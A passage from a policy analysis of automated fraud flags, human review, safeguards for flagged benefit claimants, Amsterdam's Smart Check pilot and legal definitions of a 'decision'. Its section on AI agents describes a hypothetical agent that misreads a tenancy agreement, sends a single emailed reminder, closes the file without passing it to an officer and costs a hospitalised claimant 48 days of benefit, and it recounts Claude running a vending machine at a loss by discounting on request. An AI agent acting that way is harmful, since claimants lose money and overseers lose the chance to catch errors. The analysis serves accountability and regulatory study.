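| Does not default to the system's output | Outcomes with the output shown and withheld, or results from planted cases |
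| Can get enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, types of input and main factors | Reviewers' own explanations of what the system uses |

The evidence matters because organisations often believe they meet such requirements. Investigators in Baltimore County heard that school administrators were trained in person before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody produced attendance records. In Douglas County, staff had three hours of compulsory training, but some still did not know what information the score used.

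The requirement that the reviewer not default to the system's output is the most important and the hardest to prove. When a reviewer agrees with the system, the file often looks the same whether the reviewer thought carefully or not at all. A claimant therefore can't show from her own case that the reviewer defaulted. She would need results from many cases, which only the organisation has, and Colorado's definition doesn't require anyone to collect them.

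The definition also sets no minimum time per case and no maximum workload. An officer with 60 files to review in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If reading three months of bank statements takes ten minutes, she cannot consider the primary evidence, no matter how much authority and training she has. Douglas County's teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report, with several people in the room.

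Hiding the output from reviewers prevents them from deferring to it, but may conflict with the requirement to give them enough information to understand it. Douglas County's order of work can avoid this conflict. Reviewers can first form a provisional view of the evidence, then see the output and its main factors, and explain any change in their view. This takes longer, and a reviewer who has already committed to a view may dismiss a correct warning, as some of the caseworkers may have done.

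Another gap is that review can come too late. Colorado's law offers human review only after an adverse outcome and sets no deadline for finishing it, though the attorney general's rules could add one. Ruth's officer could have met every condition in the definition and still reached her file after the rent was due. The law also doesn't require the organisation to undo what the output has already caused, or to tell everyone who received the output that a reviewer has rejected it.

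## Safeguards for people who are flagged

Ruth needed protection during the six weeks before her agency decided anything. Some safeguards cover a flagged person from when an organisation considers a hold until it closes the case. Others help the organisation and the public find out how often its flags are wrong.

| Safeguard | What an evaluator can ask to see |
|---|---|
| A stated ground for any hold | The reason on file, with the date someone wrote it |
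| A time limit on holds | The longest holds, and what happened when the limit passed |
| Access to essential money | How much the person could still spend during the hold |
| Notice | The message, and the date the organisation sent it |
| A way to contest the flag | The number of challenges, and how long each one took |
| Removal of cleared flags | Whether later scores take old flags into account |
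| Random control cases | Results for cases the model did not select |
| Audits of error by group | The number of wrong flags in each group |
| A public register | What staff must do when a flag appears |

American unemployment insurance already has versions of several of these safeguards. The states run it but must follow federal rules to receive federal money to administer it.

### A stated ground for the hold

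Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015), a state may not suspend or reduce someone's benefit solely because of a match with a federal database. It must first verify the information independently, notify the person and give them time to respond, normally 30 days. If a national list of new hires includes a claimant, for example, staff have to find out whether she started work. In a later set of answers, the department explained that the state must contact the claimant before deciding that it overpaid her, even if it has already asked the employer.

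The standard for pausing payments is lower when a state's own data lead it to doubt a claimant's identity. Criminals filed many claims in stolen names during the pandemic. In *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance UI Claims* (2021), the department let states pause payments if evidence on record gives them a reasonable basis to doubt the claimant's identity. It lists a state's own data analytics as an example of such evidence, so a fraud flag may be enough. The requirement protects claimants only if the flags are reliable.

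How reliable a flag must be depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is right, *L* the loss that a hold prevents if it is right, and *H* the harm that a hold does if it is wrong. On average, each hold prevents a loss of *p* × *L* and causes harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The organisation should therefore hold the money only if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *H* gives *L*/*H* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. At the hypothetical bank's precision of 8.3%, the loss prevented must be more than about 11 times the harm. Holding a £5,000 transfer overnight would pass this test if the delay costs an honest customer £50. Freezing her whole account for a month to protect the same £5,000 would fail it if the freeze costs her £1,000.

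The loss should include only money the organisation would not get back. If Ruth's agency can usually recover half of a wrong payment, stopping a wrong payment of £640 prevents a loss of £320. With the agency's precision of 30%, a hold is justified only if the harm to an honest claimant is below about £137. A late fee and a morning's lost wages could come to most of that. The agency should also use the precision for each kind of flag, because a claim that scores 76 is probably more likely to be honest than one that scores 95.

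The rule has weaknesses. The harm is hard to measure in pounds, and £640 matters far more to Ruth than to a government agency. Because the rule also relies only on averages, it could allow an agency to ruin a few honest people if doing so prevented enough fraud. A time limit and a protected minimum income reduce that danger.

### Time limits and essential money

The harm from a hold often grows faster than its length. Ruth might barely have noticed a one-day delay, but the five-week delay left her in debt. A hold that passes the test on the first day can therefore fail it by the third week.

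For someone who already receives unemployment benefit, the 2021 guidance requires the state to decide by the end of the week after the one in which it detects the problem, which gives it 13 days at most. If it misses the deadline, it must pay and decide afterwards. Under the same rule, Ruth's agency would have had to decide or pay by 16 March, three days before an officer opened her file.

The duty to pay makes the deadline work because the agency then bears the cost of its own delay. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight of American benefit systems, suggests that agencies consider presuming in people's favour whenever they can't review a system's output in time. This would be risky for new claims, since a criminal gang could file thousands of them, overwhelm the reviewers and wait to be paid. The U.S. Department of Labor avoids this risk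 by presuming eligibility only after a state has approved a claim and begun paying it.

An organisation can also hold only part of the money. Suppose that stopping Ruth's full £640 would do £500 of harm, but paying half would reduce the harm to £50 because her landlord agrees to wait for the rest. If the agency could recover nothing later, the full hold would prevent an average loss of £192 and cause average harm of £350. The half hold would prevent an average loss of £96 and cause average harm of £35, so only the half hold would prevent more loss than the harm it causes. A bank can similarly hold only the suspicious sum, as Thai banks promised to do in 2025.

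### Notice and a way to contest the flag

Ruth's agency told her nothing until nine days after her payment failed to arrive. An American state that questions a claimant's identity must explain the problem, list the documents it accepts, say where to send them and warn the claimant what will happen if she doesn't reply. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that, in practice, benefit notices are often vague or contradictory. Claimants may need several office visits or hours on the phone to find out what they have to prove.

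Someone who contests a flag needs to know what caused it and to reach a person who can lift the hold. According to the 2021 guidance, several claims from one internet address may come from a public library, and several from one postal address may come from a homeless shelter or a domestic violence refuge. A claimant could explain this in one phone call if she knew that the address was the problem. The department also encourages states to stop treating such addresses as signs of fraud, which would keep other residents from being flagged for the same reason.

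Many people will not contest a flag, so successful challenges are a poor measure of error. The Risk Review Team at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses data matching to check benefit claims. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, cite figures on the team's work that a member of parliament obtained. The department had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221, or about 4%. The other 96% may include fraudulent claims, claims still under review and claims from people who never replied. American states may stop further payments to someone who doesn't respond to an identity check, but they can't treat silence alone as proof that earlier payments were wrong.

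### Removing cleared flags

Once an agency clears someone, it should tell everyone who received the flag. In Baltimore County, a principal called for police help over a gun alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The agency should also make sure the cleared flag does not raise the person's next score.

An agency needs to keep some record of old flags to calculate how often its model is wrong. It can store them separately for audits, where caseworkers can't see them and the model can't use them to score the same person. It could even train the next version of the model on Ruth's claim, provided it labels the claim as honest. If the agency's investigations are any good, someone it has cleared should be less suspicious than someone it never checked, even if some officials worry that the cleared person was a fraudster with convincing papers.

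### Random control cases

A random sample can show what a model misses, as Bank of America's samples of low-scoring alerts did. It can also show whether choosing claims at random would work as well as using the model. Ruth's agency could check 500 randomly chosen claims in the same way as the flagged ones. If 10 of them (2%) were fraudulent, the model's 30% would be a large improvement, but if 140 (28%) were, the model would add almost nothing. Most people in a random sample are honest, so the agency should keep paying them during the check.

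### Amsterdam's attempt to make the errors fair

Few public bodies have tested a fraud model as thoroughly as Amsterdam tested Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The model was meant to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. Caseworkers did this by hand, and more than half of the investigations they prompted found nothing wrong. The city wanted to run fewer investigations, target them better and avoid bias.

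Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city prepared a model to score welfare applicants. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also avoided postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables but rejected the project in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

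The city then had to decide what a fair model was. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
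| Share flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the third. No adjustment could have made all four measures equal across the two groups, because the groups differed in the share of applications that merited investigation. The figures imply that this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants in the test and 47% for Dutch applicants. If the model had found half of these applications in each group, and a third of its flags in each group had been wrong, it would still have wrongly flagged about 38% of the non-Dutch applications that did not merit investigation and 22% of the Dutch ones.

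Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable, but anyone who reads that a model passed a fairness test should ask which measure the organisation used.

To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost removed the difference by nationality but widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

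From June to August 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain the new bias.

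Some of that bias may have been due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 110 of 800 women and 90 of 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Better controls might also have helped. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications.

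The project manager said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. His team wanted to keep testing for about another year, but the alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023, saying he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost an estimated €535,000. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening, though the city's analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

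Amsterdam's decision to stop using the model was defensible, since the model had not met the city's aims. But the city had also measured its caseworkers' bias, and did not try to correct it as it had tried to correct the model's. Equal error rates alone would not have protected applicants. A model that wrongly flags a fifth of every group is fair by Amsterdam's measure, but everyone it wrongly flags still faces an investigation that may delay their money.

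### What public registers leave out

People can learn from a register that a system exists, which they need to know before they can question it. Canada published its federal AI register in November 2025. Das and colleagues coded its entries for what they disclosed about each system, the procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. They studied the descriptions and not the systems in use, so a safeguard that an entry doesn't mention may still exist.

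The largest gaps in the register concern what happens after a system flags someone. Canada's border agency uses a name-matching tool called SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review its flags. A traveller can't tell whether a flag requires an officer to stop her or only suggests it. The entries also rarely describe how staff learn to interpret a system's outputs.

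The register may be missing some systems. It includes only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies, and it does not list Chinook, which the immigration department has used to process visa applications, under that name. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count of 303 automated government tools, only 4% of which had published official assessments. They conclude that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability".

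The Dutch national Algorithm Register has a fuller entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, which lists the data used and says that one employee checks each flag, a second investigates and a third decides. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still presents the model as fairer than the old process and better than staff at choosing cases. It marks the system as out of use but doesn't mention that the pilot contradicted both claims.

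A register would be more useful to a flagged person if it recorded whether payments continue during a check, how long the slowest cases take and how to challenge a flag. It should also include the share of flags that were wrong, updated when a pilot ends.

### Secrecy and cost

Officials often object that openness would help fraudsters. Currie and Spring examined 51 freedom of information requests about fraud detection at the Department for Work and Pensions. The department fully answered seven and partly answered 24. When it refused, it usually said that fraudsters could use the information to game its systems.

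Disclosing a model's exact rules could help criminals evade them. If a model flags every claim that someone files in under four minutes, a criminal who knows this can take longer. But as with a frozen bank account, confirming the hold and asking for documents reveals little beyond what the hold itself does. The U.S. Department of Labor has publicly listed many signs of a suspicious claim, including unusually fast filing, shared bank accounts and the address of a vacant property, without giving states' thresholds. If notice would endanger a particular investigation, a senior official could approve a delay with a set end date.

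Some of the British secrecy was probably unnecessary, because the risk of fraud from releasing a document doesn't depend on whether the requester complains. In response to four requests, the department released documents after the requester complained to the data protection regulator, but people who had asked for the same information without complaining did not get them.

The other common objection is that review costs money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban agree, and expect the cost to offset some of the savings agencies hope for. They advise agencies to account for it before adopting a system, and to be extremely cautious if they lack the staff for long-term oversight. Doing without review can cost more, as in Michigan, where litigation over automated fraud findings has left the state with $75 million in liability.

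Faster review may also need fewer staff than managers assume. Suppose Ruth's agency raises its 5,000 flags evenly over a year and its officers open files as quickly as new ones arrive. Ruth's file, which waited 16 days, would then have been behind about 220 others. If a first look takes half an hour, one extra officer could clear that backlog in about three weeks. After that, the existing staff could open most files within a day or two, with some spare capacity for busy weeks. The Department for Work and Pensions had cleared its own backlog by the time it stopped routinely suspending flagged claims.

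## Defining a decision when AI agents act in steps

Instead of hiring another officer, Ruth's agency could give its backlog to an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as searching records, writing to people and changing files. A fraud flag gives an evaluator one output to start from, but an agent may take dozens of small steps on a single claim, and the claimant can lose money even though no step looks like a decision. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator accepts that agentic AI has no formal legal definition and warns that such rapid automation of tasks could lead to more automated decisions.

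### An agent that lets a claim lapse

Suppose managers tell the agent to resolve incomplete applications and let it choose how. On 2 June, Samuel, who has just lost his warehouse job, applies for £640 a month towards his rent.

| Date | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Reads Samuel's tenancy agreement, sees that its end date has passed and treats his application as incomplete |
| 3 June | Emails him to ask for a current agreement within 14 days |
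| 17 June | Sends one reminder to the same address |
| 24 June | Marks the file inactive and starts on the next one |

Samuel was in hospital from 3 June to 6 July and did not read his email. He assumed the agency was still working on his claim until he phoned on 20 July and learned that he had to apply again. The agency pays only from the date of the latest application, so he lost 48 days of benefit, worth about £1,010. His first application had been complete, because his tenancy had continued from month to month and the old agreement was still valid. Unlike Ruth, he gets no arrears, and he may have nothing to appeal because nobody refused his claim.

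The agent made its only judgment about Samuel's case on 3 June, when it misread the tenancy agreement. That mistake alone did little harm, since an officer who opened the file the next day could have corrected it. The request for a document, which looks harmless because officials routinely send them, set a deadline. If Samuel missed it, the agency would act on his failure to reply rather than on his circumstances.

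The agent made an easily overlooked choice when it sent the reminder by email. Managers had not fixed the number of reminders or how to send them, so it could have phoned or written by post. If each email has a 20% chance of going unread, the share of claimants who miss both could be close to 20%, because someone who misses the first while in hospital will probably miss the second. The share would be 4% if the two chances were independent.

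Marking the file inactive is the most natural step to call the decision, because it cost Samuel his money. It did so only because of the agency's payment rule. If claimants could reopen an inactive file and keep their original date, the same step would be routine administration. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a step's name whether it matters.

The agent then continued without passing the file to anyone, which removed the last chance for a person to notice the mistake. An auditor who checked only the step on 24 June would find nothing wrong, since the deadline had passed and Samuel had not replied. The auditor would have to go back to 3 June to find the error.

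Checking each step separately can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the agent handles each of the four steps correctly for 97% of eligible claimants, and one mistake is enough to lose a claim. Only 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, of eligible claimants would get through all four steps. Of 10,000 eligible people, about 1,150 would lose their claims, even though every step would pass a test that allowed 5% errors. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them later. Officers correct some of each other's mistakes, so an agency that replaces several officers with one agent should check whether anyone still does this.

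### What agents already do

Samuel's agent is invented, but it needs no unusual abilities. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the most common kinds of agent that organisations deploy. Customer service agents process refunds and change orders, finance agents check invoices and trigger payments, and health-care agents process prior authorisations, the approvals that insurers often require before treatment. Because these are typical tasks rather than case studies, they don't show how many patients or customers agents have harmed, but the same pattern could easily occur in any of them. For example, an insurer's agent could let a request for surgery lapse because a clinic never answered an email about a missing scan.

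A better-documented example of small steps adding up is an office vending machine that the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run for a month in 2025. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that Claude found products people wanted but lost money, because it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. They stress that the failure was not a single wrong output. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's.

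The stakes were trivial and newer models may run a shop better, but the experiment illustrates a legal difficulty. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy assumes a clear standard for judging an output right or wrong. An evaluator can check whether Samuel's tenancy agreement was valid, but it is much less clear whether sending one reminder was accurate.

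Older software could have closed Samuel's file too. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), programmers wrote the rules by hand for benefit platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. If such a platform sent one reminder and then closed the file, an evaluator could find the rule and ask who approved it. In Samuel's case, no official chose to send only one reminder. The paper warns that systems which act proactively spread discretionary power more widely and put pressure on traditional procedural safeguards.

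### How the EU's draft guidelines treat agents

A supplier might try to avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties by splitting Samuel's agent into three products. One would read documents and spot gaps, another would write to claimants, and a third would update the status of files. The first resembles a system that spots incomplete forms and starts returning them, which the European Commission gives as an example of a possible exemption. The other two could also look like office tools.

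The Commission's draft guidelines would not allow this, because they treat linked components that jointly influence a decision as one system. This includes agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component that could be exempt on its own loses the exemption as part of such a system. The three products together determine whether the agency continues with a claim, so the supplier would have to assess them together.

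The supplier could still argue that its agent never evaluates eligibility. But under the draft, a system used only to grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits is also high-risk, even if it plays no part in evaluating eligibility. The agency might reply that it did not deny Samuel's claim but let it lapse. However, the Commission regards a fraud flag as high-risk partly because it can delay or suspend a benefit, and a lapsed claim restricts access more than a delay does. The agent is therefore probably high-risk under the draft.

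The rule on linked components matters more for this agent than for the model that scored Ruth. That model profiles people, so its supplier could not exempt it anyway. By contrast, checking the end date on a tenancy agreement does not evaluate Samuel as a person. If the agent used claimants' past behaviour to predict who would answer, and chased only those people, it would be profiling claimants and could not be exempt.

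The draft still leaves room to exempt parts of an agent that perform procedural or preparatory functions, if they are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence a case. A tool that archives letters after an officer has closed a case would probably qualify. A translation tool might not, even though the Commission generally exempts software that translates benefit applications because translation does not decide eligibility. Suppose Samuel had written in Polish that he would be in hospital until July, and the tool mistranslated this as "since July". If the agent relied on the translation when it closed his file, the tool would have fed the output that cost him his money.

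Read literally, paragraph 90 of the draft denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", even if the parts have no joint influence on a decision. Paragraphs 75 and 76 are narrower, because they require a joint high-risk purpose and allow for separable parts. The law firm commentary *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (Freshfields, 2026) follows the narrower reading, which fits the rest of the draft better. The Commission may remove the inconsistency in the final version, which the software vendor Secure Privacy (2026) expects by the end of 2026.

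### General-purpose agents and shared responsibility

Classification is harder when an office buys a general-purpose agent, because an official can give it a new purpose with a one-sentence instruction, without buying or changing any software. As with a general fraud score, the provider must consistently exclude high-risk uses to avoid the high-risk duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that providers should either restrict what customers can do with the agent or design it to meet the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

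If the provider excludes benefits work but an agency uses the agent for it anyway, the agency may legally become the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then share technical documents, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt its system for high-risk use. The agency would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

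Even without a change of purpose, several people could plausibly blame each other for Samuel's loss. The supplier built the part that misread his tenancy agreement, managers wrote the instruction and the payment rule, and the agent chose to send one reminder. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it becomes harder to identify who controlled a decision as an agent plans, delegates and revises its actions. It says many duties already exist in fragments and need to be made to work across everyone involved. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that a provider and a deployer might be jointly responsible for personal data under the GDPR. Joint responsibility would help Samuel only if he could complain to either of them without first working out whose mistake it was.

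*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes a way to supervise agents without identifying a single decision. Each action would belong to a type of decision, each type to a process, and each process to a field of work. Closing Samuel's file on 24 June would belong to the type "closing a file", within the process of handling applications, within the field of public benefits. The action would take the risk label of its type, and the software would combine that label with current information, such as the model's confidence, to determine how much human oversight the action needs. The agent could then send most requests by itself but need an officer's approval to close a file.

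This approach is promising because it directs officers' time to the steps that matter, but it depends on who assigns the labels. If managers label "mark inactive" as housekeeping, every lapsed claim will be treated as low risk. A simpler safeguard is to limit the agent's permissions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* mentions a draft European standard under which an email assistant would have permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Ruth's agency could let its agent ask for documents but not change a claim's status. An officer would then have to close each file, though a busy officer might approve 200 closures without opening any of the files.

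### Colorado's word "action"

Colorado's law suits AI agents well because it covers an "action" as well as a decision. If a lender's agent marks a loan application inactive after one unanswered email, that is plainly an action, so the applicant need not prove that the lender decided anything.

The lender is unlikely to avoid the Colorado law by calling the agent's work "workflow management" or clerical. The exclusion for workflow management, like the one for routing, does not cover processes that materially influence access. Clerical uses don't count as material influence under the law, but a status change that ends an application is hardly clerical. The law also excludes chatbots and similar technology, but only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a use policy prohibits that use. A lender that sets up an agent to process loan applications would not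 qualify.

However, the applicant's rights to an explanation and a human review depend on an "adverse outcome", which the law defines as a kind of "decision", without mentioning actions. "Decision" is better read here as shorthand for the consequential decision that the law has already defined, since otherwise the law would cover harmful actions but give people few rights against them. The lender could still argue that the legislature left out actions on purpose. A lender that doesn't think it made a decision also may not tell the applicant about these rights.

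### Five definitions of a decision

Under the narrowest definition, a decision is a *formal legal act*. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a court judgment and a ruling on a pension as examples of decisions with legal effects. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions similarly offers appeals only against payment decisions. Formal acts are easy to identify, but they include trivial ones, such as a notice of a standard yearly pension increase.

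Another definition of a decision is an *outcome reached without a human*. Article 22 of the GDPR, the British provisions that replaced it and California's privacy rules use versions of this definition. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) says it is debatable how far Article 22 applies to decisions that are largely, but not solely, automated. An organisation can therefore try to avoid such a rule by adding a person to the process. The definition also covers claims that software approves immediately, even though those claimants seldom need protection.

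In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU extended the definition of a decision to include an output that others rely on heavily. This covers scores that a company sells for others to act on, but also the output of software that people have good reason to rely on, such as a tool that correctly calculates a claimant's age from her date of birth.

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's law use a test of whether an output has *material influence* on a decision. This test covers systems that shape a decision without determining it, and an evaluator can measure their influence by comparing decisions made with and without the output. But useful tools also influence decisions. For example, a search engine may change the result in a claimant's favour by finding a regulation that an officer had forgotten.

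The broadest definition of a decision is *any step that significantly changes a person's situation*. The laws discussed here contain parts of this definition, but none adopts it in full. The GDPR's preamble allows a decision to include a "measure", Colorado's definition includes an action, and the Dutch court in the SyRI case found that a risk report significantly affected people even though it had no legal effect. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that merely improves an official's work should not change people's "rights, protection, legal or economic position". A general rule could borrow this wording and treat any step that significantly changes one of these as a decision. Without the word "significantly", the rule would also cover minor changes, such as a rescheduled appointment.

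The table applies the definitions to four cases and does not account for exclusions such as Colorado's for fraud prevention. In the triage case, a hospital patient scores too low to get regular calls from a nurse.

| Definition | Ruth's flag and paused payments | Automatic account freeze | Low triage rank | Samuel's inactive file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal legal act | No | No | No | No, unless the law treats a lapsed claim as a refusal |
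| Outcome reached without a human | Yes for the pause, no for the approval | Yes, until an employee reviews it | Yes, if nobody looks below the cut-off | Yes |
| Output that others rely on heavily | Yes for the pause, no for the approval | No, if the software freezes the account itself | Yes, if the nurse phones only patients above the cut-off | No, because the agent acts on its own output |
| Output with material influence | Only if a delay counts as an outcome | Only if the freeze counts as an outcome | Yes, if the rank determines who gets calls | Only if a lapsed claim counts as an outcome |
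| Step that significantly changes a situation | Yes | Yes, unless it is brief | Only if missing out on help counts as a change | Yes |

The reliance definition works worst where software acts most independently. It was designed for cases where one party produces a score and another uses it, but when an agent acts on its own conclusions, there is no second party to rely on them. Article 22 has no gap here because it already covers outcomes reached without a human. But a law that used reliance as its only test would not cover such an agent, even though it would cover a score that an official relies on.

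The material influence test gives an uncertain result in three of the four cases because it depends on whether an output affects an outcome but doesn't define "outcome". If only the final ruling on a claim counts, Ruth's flag had no influence and Samuel's claim never had an outcome. Both cases are covered if a stopped payment or a lapsed claim counts. Legislators who want to keep this test could solve much of the problem by listing delays, holds and lapsed claims as outcomes.

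Even the broadest definition is hard to apply to the patient, because her situation stays the same when the hospital ranks her low. The effect can be seen only by comparing what happened to her with what would have happened if she had ranked higher. Researchers can make that comparison for groups of patients near a cut-off, but usually not for one person, so she could rarely prove that her rank was a decision about her.

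### Keeping a broad definition from covering all software

Lawmakers have good reason to avoid the broadest definition, since almost any program can affect someone's situation. The Colorado General Assembly evidently worried about covering too much even with a narrower definition, because it excluded calculators, spell-checkers, firewalls and web hosting by name.

A list of harmless tools only partly solves the problem, because the harm depends on what an organisation does with a tool. Colorado's list excludes databases, but Samuel lost his money when an agent changed one word in a database. The exclusion probably would not cover the agent, because the agent is not a database. Still, it could be hard to tell what the exclusion covers when a supplier combines listed and unlisted tools.

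Thresholds based on effects are more precise. They can cover severity (what a person loses), duration (how long the loss can last) and reversibility (whether the organisation will restore what it took). A law could combine all three by counting a step as a decision if it withholds or ends someone's income, housing, health care or access to a bank account, and either the loss could last more than two working days before a person reviews the step or the organisation will not restore what it took.

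Under this rule, a text message that asks a customer to confirm a payment is not a decision if the delay ends when she replies and an employee reviews the hold within two days if she doesn't. A request for a tenancy agreement isn't one either, since it withholds nothing by itself. Ruth's pause is a decision because nobody had to look at her file within two days. Samuel's lapsed claim is also a decision, because the agency would not restore the 48 days.

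Far fewer steps would count than the objection suggests. Suppose the software at Ruth's agency takes a million actions a year, mostly opening documents, drafting letters and updating addresses. If it pauses payments 5,000 times and lets claims lapse 2,000 times, the rule covers 7,000 actions, or 0.7% of the total. Another agency might have a higher share, but it could count the covered actions in its own records before a law took effect.

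The rule should depend on how long a step *could* last, because nobody knows on the first day how long it will. This also gives organisations a reason to set time limits. If Ruth's agency automatically released payments when no officer had opened the file within two days, it would remove most of the harm, and its pauses would no longer count as decisions that trigger the duties.

An organisation could also try to avoid the law by dividing a long hold into short ones. For example, a bank's agent might freeze an account for two days, release it for an hour and freeze it again. The law would have to add together linked steps that affect the same person, much as the Commission's draft adds together linked components. The time between two steps can't be the only test of whether they are linked, because the agent in Samuel's case waited a week between sending him a reminder and closing his file.

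A threshold would also give someone with large savings the same protection as Ruth, although a missed payment would hurt them less. The alternative, investigating every claimant's finances before deciding whether a pause counted as a decision, would be slower and more intrusive. Low rankings are a harder problem. If a hospital phones 500 patients out of 20,000, it may have withheld care from some of the other 19,500, but it would be absurd to send each of them an explanation and offer an appeal. Requiring the hospital to check a random sample of low-ranked patients would be more useful than individual rights.

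Duties can also vary with the effect. Samuel's lapsed claim might require a phone call and an officer's approval, but not a full assessment of the system's impact on society. A broad definition of a decision is much less burdensome if the first duty it triggers is having a person look at the file.

The loss of legal certainty is a stronger objection to thresholds than the number of steps they cover, because a formal refusal is easier to recognise than a significant change in someone's economic position. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance which file statuses and holds meet the thresholds, and by making the software record each time one is used. The log could then show the exact minute the agent closed Samuel's file. The law would still have to make someone responsible for that entry, and the agency is the obvious choice because it gave the agent the task and the power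 to close files.

The definition would also cover steps that involve no AI, unless legislators limited it to software. With that limit, Samuel would have rights if an agent closed his file but not if a clerk did so after the same two emails, although he would lose £1,010 either way. Benefits law can avoid that difference by imposing duties whenever a payment is stopped. The American rules on unemployment benefits already do this for some identity checks, because their deadline applies whether a person or a program flagged the claimant's identity.
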